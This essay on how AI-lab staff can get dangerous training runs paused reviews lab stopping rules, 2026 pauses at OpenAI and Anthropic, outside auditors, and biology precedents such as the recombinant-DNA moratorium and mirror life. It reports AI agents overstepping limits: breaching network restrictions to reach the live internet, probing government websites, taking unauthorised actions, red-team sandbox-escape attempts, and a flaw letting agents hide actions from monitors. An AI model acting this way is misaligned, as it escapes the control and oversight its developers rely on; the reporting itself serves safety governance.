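Anthropic used to have the plainest commitment, a pledge to pause training, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. In most cases its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer now decide whether development continues. In August Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

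Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had committed the company to pausing development when a model reached the Critical threshold, so that it could work out further safeguards. The 2025 version lets the board reverse the leadership's decisions. It also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided it announces the change.

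According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Despite the awkward timing, the rewrite doesn't necessarily weaken the framework. OpenAI said the old version didn't adequately address what models can do during training, and the safeguards it announced that month were stricter than its earlier ones.

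Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has been the least definite about pausing. In the first version, from 2024, the company said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause deployment or development or adopt additional protocols. Under the September 2025 version, an internal governance body decides whether the safety case for a model is good enough to release it. Ana could cite such a policy in a meeting, but Ben could reply that an additional protocol satisfies it.

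Someone also has to apply the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### OpenAI's first pause, in the summer of 2026

OpenAI gave two reasons for its first pause. One was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The company immediately stopped its most advanced models from producing output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI, it soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, and then considered each job separately. The other reason was that OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have critical hacking ability.

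It is unclear when the two-week halt in reinforcement learning began, and OpenAI didn't answer that question for Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). The company has described the cause in different ways. In July, Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini.

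During the halt, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring to more jobs. They also ran smaller training runs and tests to check the new safeguards, and moved safety and alignment work (research on making models behave as intended) to the secure environments first. The Verge reported that product work and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI therefore mostly avoided Arnold's worry that managers would have to face rooms full of idle researchers.

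By 18 August the two-week halt was over, but the largest planned run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, less than four weeks after determining that it might be Critical for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) describes it as the first model the company had given that rating. That interval could have been long enough, since a rule that requires a halt until the safeguards are ready allows a short one. But outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI released Astra because the safeguards were ready or because it didn't want to wait any longer.

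### The second pause, in September

The second pause began when an assumption in OpenAI's safety case for a training run failed. The company had assumed that the model couldn't access the live internet, but on 20 September an agent in the run, which was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. In the statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said the pause would last until it had confirmed the fix and attacked the system again to look for other weaknesses.

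OpenAI announced the wider pause around 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its defences, and it resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, measured from the incident. The wider pause continued for about six days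 after it became public. OpenAI described the restart on 23 October, three weeks later.

For both pauses, OpenAI wrote only that "we" had decided, so it is unclear who first proposed stopping, whether anyone argued against it, or how long the argument took. Under the company's framework, its leaders would have had the final say.

### Would OpenAI have stopped without an accident?

The two pauses are weak evidence that an employee in Ana's position could get a colleague's run stopped. Both followed an incident that nobody could dismiss as a personal worry, and both covered many projects at once. Stopping the whole company is far less awkward than asking one colleague to stop, because Ben can tell his team that the new security rules apply to everyone, and nobody has to say that his run in particular is too dangerous.

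Still, OpenAI has sometimes acted before a public accident. It restricted work on Astra because of what its own tests suggested the model could do, before Astra had attacked anyone. When the September run broke an assumption in OpenAI's own safety case, the company treated that as a reason to stop the run, before the public knew about it. That decision is the closest OpenAI has come to applying a stopping rule of the kind that helped in the experiments. Ana might manage something similar if Ben had to list, before starting his run, the assumptions it depends on. She would then only need to show that one of them was false.

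OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, which is better evidence that staff can make a difference. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had also failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. The researchers could therefore cite failed tests, and they were objecting to a release. Holding back a release still leaves the finished model available for internal use.

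They also raised their concerns at an unusually good time. Training was already on hold, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public and, according to Fortune (2026), seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. An objector could expect to be taken more seriously that week than in the spring, when the two employees who asked for better monitoring were told that the tests had to move quickly.

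Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can pause without a written promise to do so. Anthropic no longer had such a pledge, yet by the start of September it disclosed that it had paused work in some training environments. This pause also followed an incident. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company's own models had taken unauthorised actions, that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, and that METR was to review what had happened.

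### Keeping friends out of the decision

Suppose five managers review Ben's run and act on their average estimate. Three put the risk at 5%, but the other two are close friends of his and put it at 2%. The average is 3.8%, just below the threshold, so the run goes ahead. If the friends step aside, the average is 5% and the run stops. Judges and scientists who review grant applications follow the same rule, called recusal. Sutskever waited for something similar at OpenAI, holding back until the board had fewer of Altman's friends on it.

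The friends may know more about the run than anyone else on the panel, so they could explain what they know and leave before the others decide. Declaring the friendship and staying is riskier. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. They suggested about $20 on average when the guesser didn't know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 when the guesser did. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

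Even recusal may not remove all the favouritism. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review*, analysed 114 applications for research fellowships in Sweden. Reviewers couldn't score applicants they had ties to, but those applicants still scored 0.22 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 than others with similar records, because the remaining reviewers favoured their colleagues' associates. Sandström and Hällsten (2008) studied the same research council again in *Persistent Nepotism in Peer-Review* and found an advantage of about 15%. Ben's two friends could leave the room and still influence three managers who have to work with them the next day. A panel from another part of the company would be better, and a panel from outside the company would be better still.

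### The auditors of December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have those standards to check against.

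Outsiders can find problems that staff have missed. Earlier in 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. Reuters reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Without the power to check again, or to keep a run on hold until they have, reviewers must rely on the project owner's word about whether the vulnerabilities have been fixed, which is the most important part.

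A company that hires its own auditor can replace one it finds too strict. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

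An AI auditor has no equivalent of a smokestack reading, so a lenient judgement would be even harder to detect. It therefore matters for the accord who picks and pays the auditors. The companies may also not want much outside scrutiny. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or block plans in Massachusetts and elsewhere to make outside audits compulsory.

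A good auditor could still help Ana a lot. If the auditor privately asks everyone who has seen Ben's plans what worries them, she only has to answer a question, which is much easier than raising the subject herself. But she has to trust that she is allowed to speak to the auditor. That trust may be scarce at OpenAI after the company fired the employee who was METR's technical contact, even if it had good reasons.

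### Rules that a company can rewrite

A company can rewrite its own stopping rules. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before it ever had to pause under it, and OpenAI began rewriting its thresholds as its models reached them. Ana might reasonably wonder why she should rely on a rule that the company will drop as soon as following it would hurt the company.

A rule can help her even if it isn't permanent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company's leaders would change the rule rather than stop Ben's run. Her chance of success falls from 80% to 40%, which is still twice what it was when she could rely only on persuasion. The leaders would also have to change the rule openly and explain to the staff why a test that everyone accepted in the spring no longer counts. California's SB 53 adds some outside pressure by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks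 within 30 days, along with a justification, though it doesn't require the justification to be a good one.

Some changes to stopping rules are sensible. People who wrote thresholds in 2023 had to guess what models would be able to do in 2026, and a rule that nobody could change would sometimes stop safe projects for years. The timing of a change and who has to agree to it matter more than whether the rule changes at all.

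Competition gives companies a strong reason to loosen a stopping rule. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told The Verge that voluntarily slowing down "worsens your positioning in the race" (quoted in eWeek). In August, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). In September, he told staff that a voluntary pause might be possible if rivals joined in (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

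OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't define the threshold or how a company would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A single company couldn't quietly loosen a shared rule, although the companies might all agree to loosen it.

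A company can make its own stopping rules harder to evade without waiting for its competitors. It could let its leaders change a rule at any time, but apply the new version only to runs that haven't started. They could then relax the rule for next year's projects if they had good reasons, but not to rescue Ben's.

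## How to ask a colleague to stop, and how to respond

Ana can ask Ben to stop his run even if she has no rule to cite, no auditor to talk to and no authority to halt it. At least twice, biologists have given up promising experiments because other scientists raised concerns, although no rule required them to. Several of those biologists have described how they changed their minds.

### Pollack's phone call to Berg

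In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in some animals, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That June she took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and described her plan during a class discussion about safety. Her teacher, a young researcher named Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer gene among people. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, he phoned Berg and urged him not to do the experiment.

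Berg told Discover in 2005 that he was annoyed and told the caller "to go to hell". Time's *Doomsday*, which appeared much closer to the events, describes him as listening politely but seeing no reason for alarm. In both accounts, the call didn't immediately persuade him. He had a fair argument, since many laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and some early polio vaccine had accidentally contained it without apparent harm.

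Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg then consulted Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist who had worked on the safety of biological weapons. He also visited virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) who studied SV40. Berg told *Discover* he decided that he couldn't know the experiment was "100 percent safe". That standard would rule out nearly all research, but he applied it to only one experiment, and his laboratory had plenty of others. He suspended the work that winter, and early in 1972 he assured Pollack that his laboratory would not try to copy SV40 genes in *E. coli*.

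Pollack persuaded Mertz, who would have done the experiment, before he persuaded Berg, her boss. In a 1977 interview that Yi quotes, Mertz recalled being uneasy about genetic engineering in general. After Pollack raised a danger she hadn't seriously considered, she told Berg she wouldn't pursue the project.

The laboratory carried on with the less risky part of the work. In October 1971 one of Mertz's colleagues joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, and the following year Mertz helped find a much easier way to join them. But nobody in the laboratory put the combined DNA into living cells. When someone at a conference in August 1972 asked Mertz whether she had tried, she said she had sterilised it instead.

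In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, announced at a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the method to copy genes for drug resistance in bacteria. Worried scientists there asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and Berg came to lead its panel. In 1974, three years after Pollack had called him with a similar request, Berg and other leading researchers wrote a letter that called on "scientists throughout the world" to suspend certain experiments until the hazards could be assessed. The DNA Learning Center's *Reaction to outrage over recombinant DNA, Paul Berg* describes the letter.

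At a meeting Berg had organised in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety precautions would delay progress against cancer. Even if five or ten people died, he said, that might be a small loss compared with the lives the research would save.

### The biologists who gave up mirror life

Mirror bacteria don't exist yet. Their molecules would be mirror images of the ones in natural life, as a left hand is of a right. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them, so they could spread unchecked and cause fatal infections.

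The synthetic biologist John Glass recalls that everybody at a 2019 workshop thought the idea of making mirror cells was cool, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The US National Science Foundation then awarded $3 million for work towards mirror cells, Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports. Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the four lead researchers on what the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* calls the only funded grant on mirror cells.

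Adamala gave her own account on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Don't Make Mirror Life*. She had just started her laboratory, and this was one of its first grants. She assumed someone could build in safeguards, and thinks she may have been "trying not to think too hard" about the downsides because the applications excited her. She changed her mind gradually, as she talked to people who worked on biological safety and learned what keeps ordinary organisms in check.

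She and a few others took their concerns to more scientists and asked them to "prove us wrong". Those who couldn't find a flaw became co-authors. The group considered going straight to the government to frighten it into a ban, but decided that rules wouldn't work unless researchers believed in them. In December 2024, 38 researchers published their warning in *Science*, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). They included Adamala, Glass and others who had worked towards mirror cells. Evans et al. (2025) call the article notable for stating unequivocally that mirror organisms "should not be created".

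Adamala said that everyone who joined the group and reviewed the evidence was convinced. She also said they might have approached only people they knew would be reasonable, which makes that agreement less impressive.

The researchers gave up a project they found fascinating, but they could keep most of their work. Adamala and Glass argue in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that research on small mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs, should continue freely. Adamala still builds synthetic cells from ordinary molecules. According to a 2025 presentation at the National Academies, mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away and were expected to have limited practical benefit.

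The warning seems to have worked so far. Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. But they don't think scientists' self-restraint is enough. *Mirror Life* (2025) points to a debate in *Nature* about how far to restrict related research, including whether to stop work on mirror-image molecular biology. That question is harder because it affects experiments people are doing now.

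### When scientists confront colleagues about misconduct

Pollack's call became famous because Berg stopped. A call that achieved nothing would probably have left no record, so Ana can't judge from these two cases how often asking works. A survey of scientists who suspected colleagues of misconduct or careless research gives a better idea. *Peers nip misconduct in the bud* (Koocher and Keith-Spiegel, 2010) concluded from it that an informal word can often avert irresponsible behaviour and is less risky than people fear.

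In their guide *Responding to Research Wrongdoing*, Keith-Spiegel, Sieber and Koocher (2010) report that, of the 2,599 NIH-funded scientists who took part in their study, all but 406 knew of at least one incident. Of those who did, 63% had intervened, though 94% of all participants thought researchers had a responsibility to intervene, especially in serious cases.

Scientists who intervened found the outcome satisfying in 39% of incidents, unsatisfying in 35% and neither in 27%. Half of them suffered no negative repercussions, and 10% said their status rose. The guide presents this as reassuring, though it also implies that the other half did suffer repercussions. Even so, only a third would have acted differently, and most of those wished they had been more forceful or acted sooner. About a tenth of that third would not have intervened.

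The guide gives no figure for damaged friendships. One scientist pointed out copied sentences in a colleague's manuscript, and the colleague still thanks him in private for "saving his hide". Another talked a struggling colleague out of submitting a poor project, and the two now work on a different one together. Some interventions led to anger, gossip or ostracism, although the guide says this wasn't the norm. People chose when to intervene, and presumably did so more often when they expected it to go well, so those who kept quiet might have fared worse if they had spoken up.

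Misconduct also differs from risk. Laboratory notes may prove that a scientist invented data, but they can't show whether Ben's run will cause an accident. Ana therefore has weaker evidence, but she also doesn't need to accuse him of anything. The guide says that preventing a problem may be the best use of an informal conversation, because formal investigations aren't designed for things nobody has done yet.

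### How Ana could ask

Ana should usually speak to Ben privately first, so that he can change his mind without an audience. The guide recommends meeting in person, in an office, rather than emailing. Simmons College's *Scientific Policing's Toughest Weapon* reports that informal interventions in the survey corrected the problem slightly more often than formal ones. But people probably took the worst cases to the authorities, which would make formal action look less effective than it was.

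She can bring someone with her. Scientists who did so rated the outcome as more successful than those who went alone, perhaps because they had stronger evidence to begin with. But two people can look like an ambush, so the guide suggests choosing someone who has a legitimate stake in the matter and whom Ben doesn't already dislike.

If Ben refuses, Ana should tell the rest of the team about her concern. Otherwise they won't know she was worried, and may go on taking her calm as a good sign. Adamala's group went public partly because others might have taken up the idea if the group had quietly dropped it.

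Ana should question the project, not Ben. The survey found that interventions went much better when the scientist intervening thought the mistake might be unintentional. According to the guide, these scientists probably asked for an explanation instead of making an accusation. Honest mistakes may also be easier to fix. The guide suggests openings such as "Maybe I'm missing something, but it seems…", which also leaves room for Ana to be wrong. The most satisfied people in the survey were those who learned that their suspicions were wrong.

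Courtesy isn't always necessary. Pollack insisted that the experiment stop immediately, and he eventually got his way. But he also named a specific hazard, which involved a possible cancer gene and a bacterium that lives in people. Berg could ask virologists about that. Similarly, "the test environment can still reach the internet" gives Ben something to check, which "I have a bad feeling about this run" does not.

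It also helps to suggest an alternative. Berg's laboratory could keep working with DNA in test tubes, and Adamala could keep building ordinary synthetic cells. Suppose Ana asks Ben to train a half-size version first. This would cost $1 million and avert 30% of the expected loss. If Ben puts the chance of an accident at 2%, he should still refuse to cancel, but the smaller run averts

0.02 × 0.3 × $200 million = $1.2 million,

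which is more than it costs. He can agree to it without accepting Ana's estimate.

By her own estimate of 10%, the smaller run would leave the company $5 million better off, compared with $6 million for cancelling. If she has a 60% chance of getting the smaller run and a 20% chance of getting the run cancelled, asking for the smaller run has an expected value of $3 million, against $1.2 million for asking to cancel. Asking for less helps only if the alternative reduces the risk. Pollack could have asked Berg to put the virus genes into a smaller flask of *E. coli*, and Berg might have agreed at once, but the smaller flask would not have meaningfully reduced the risk.

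Finally, Ana should say what would change her mind, so that Ben knows how he could resume his run. Adamala and Glass would accept mirror bacteria if compelling evidence showed that the risks were acceptable. Adamala has suggested studying how well mirror-image antibiotics would work and what food mirror cells could live on. She also warned against taking such experiments too far, because they could bring researchers closer to making mirror bacteria. Ana has the same difficulty if the only convincing way to test whether Ben's run is safe is to carry it out.

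### How Ben could respond

Ben may well be annoyed, as Berg was, but he can thank Ana and say he will think about it, so that he doesn't decide while annoyed. One statistician in the misconduct survey nervously told the head of a large study that the comparisons he wanted would produce false positives. The head replied, "Thanks, that's what I hired you for." Thanking Ana doesn't commit Ben to agreeing with her, and she and anyone who hears about it will find it easier to raise a concern next time.

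Ben should then consult someone who isn't involved in the run. Berg did this well, since the NIH virologists knew the virus and had no stake in his experiment. Adamala needed ecologists and immunologists because people who knew how to build cells didn't necessarily know what would happen if one escaped. Ben and Ana should choose the adviser together, because Ben may pick a friend if he chooses alone and may dismiss the answer if Ana does.

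Ben should also promise an answer by a particular date. Berg took about six months to suspend the work and longer still to reassure Pollack. The delay did little harm, because Mertz had already decided not to do the experiment. Ben's run starts next month, so an answer that slow would amount to a refusal. He should pick a date before the run starts and postpone it if he isn't ready to answer by then.

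### Credit for stopped work

In Yi's account, Berg's group lost the credit for being first to clone genes because it had been cautious. Cohen and Boyer built on the method that Mertz had helped to develop. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with them to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Morrow chose frog DNA because it was much less likely than a tumour virus to raise safety concerns. Berg learned of the experiment only after they had finished it, and was quite upset.

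Mertz might have been the first herself. Instead, Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of the basic technique, which Stanford applied to patent in November 1974. Yi argues that the suspension of work on tumour viruses inadvertently gave them the opportunity. Mertz also missed out partly because her ethical doubts led her towards other research. She kept some credit by publishing the safer part of her work, and that publication later complicated the patent.

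An AI company could treat Ben better by counting his eight months of preparation in his next promotion review and crediting him on any later project that uses the code. It should reward careful work and a sound decision, not the number of runs he stops, or somebody will start planning hopeless projects to be rewarded for abandoning them. Neither Berg nor Adamala needed a promise of credit to stop, but people who remember what happened to Mertz might conclude that if they stop, someone else will get the credit.

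### Personal red lines

People can also tell their colleagues in advance what would make them stop a project or leave the company. A personal red line like this binds only the person who states it, unlike a formal stopping rule. At the party with the Anthropic researcher, lovkush suggested that staff at leading AI companies publish their red lines. The researcher expected a box-ticking exercise in which people would copy and paste something meaningless.

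Lovkush proposed that staff instead post a short statement every six months saying they had reflected on the risks and benefits of their job and decided to stay or leave. The idea was that most people wouldn't claim to have reflected if they hadn't. That seems optimistic, since such a statement is even easier to copy than a list of red lines.

The researcher's objection is a good reason to make red lines specific. "I'll stop my run if the half-size version gets out of its test environment" is much harder to evade than "I would leave if we became irresponsible", which commits nobody to anything. Ben could tell Ana his red line over lunch, months before the run, and she would later find it easier to remind him of his own words than to make a new demand.

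Sticking to a red line can still be difficult. Mertz later recalled deciding to have nothing more to do with this kind of DNA research. Yet in November 1973 she wrote to another scientist about the frog experiment and added, "Think of the possibilities." She didn't go back to the work, but she clearly still felt its appeal.

The closest evidence on whether red lines help comes from the business experiments in which people who had set minimum targets were less likely to keep funding a failing product. The biology cases don't test this, because neither Berg nor Adamala seems to have announced a red line beforehand.

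### Rehearsing the conversation

Kokotajlo wanted people to practise before the stakes were high. In *Preparing for “The Talk” with AI projects*, he proposed coaching for those who were shy, spoke badly in public or became flustered. Others might need to hear that they came across as arrogant, aggressive or paranoid. He also wanted people to rewrite the arguments about AI risk for sceptical, impatient researchers rather than friends who already agreed.

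For practice, he suggested role-play like the mock dissertation defences and mock job talks that he had seen help academics. People could also try to convince sceptical friends that their favourite AI design might kill them. He offered no test of whether this would work. The airline training made crews more assertive in exercises but did not clearly make flights safer, which is a reason not to expect too much.

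The misconduct guide includes something similar. In its example, a colleague called Midge suggests reusing material from someone else's unfunded grant proposal, which she had seen as a reviewer. If challenged, Midge might apologise because she had forgotten the rules, or she might say that everybody does it. The guide recommends preparing for such replies. Ana could likewise prepare answers in case Ben says that the risk is tiny, that it is too late to stop or that a rival will do it anyway.

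Kokotajlo's critic thought seeming overconfident might be a bigger danger than Kokotajlo realised. Practice could make an objector better at winning the argument without making them more likely to be right. Ana should therefore practise with someone who knows the subject and will tell her if her argument is bad. Ben could also use some practice, particularly at responding to objections without hostility.

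### When the answer is no

Berg and Adamala could stop without abandoning a product or disappointing customers. In 1971 nobody was selling anything made with the technique that Mertz hoped to use. Restraint seems to have become harder as the technique became valuable. Yi notes that during the race to clone insulin later in the decade, UCSF researchers broke the safety rules that had followed the moratorium.

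Adamala doubted that her approach would work as well for AI. She pointed out that no one had "lost billions of dollars" by giving up mirror life, and thought it would be much harder to persuade people to restrict a technology that already makes them money. She also expected dangerous AI research to be harder to separate from the rest. Ben's employer has customers and investors waiting, and much of what makes his run dangerous may also make the finished model useful.

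Most of the dissatisfied scientists in the misconduct survey had colleagues who denied the problem or did nothing to correct it. Ben could do everything right by thanking Ana, consulting an expert in the relevant field and answering on the day he promised, and still say no. He might be right, but if Ana still thinks the run is too dangerous, asking more nicely probably won't help, and she will need to go to someone who can halt it.
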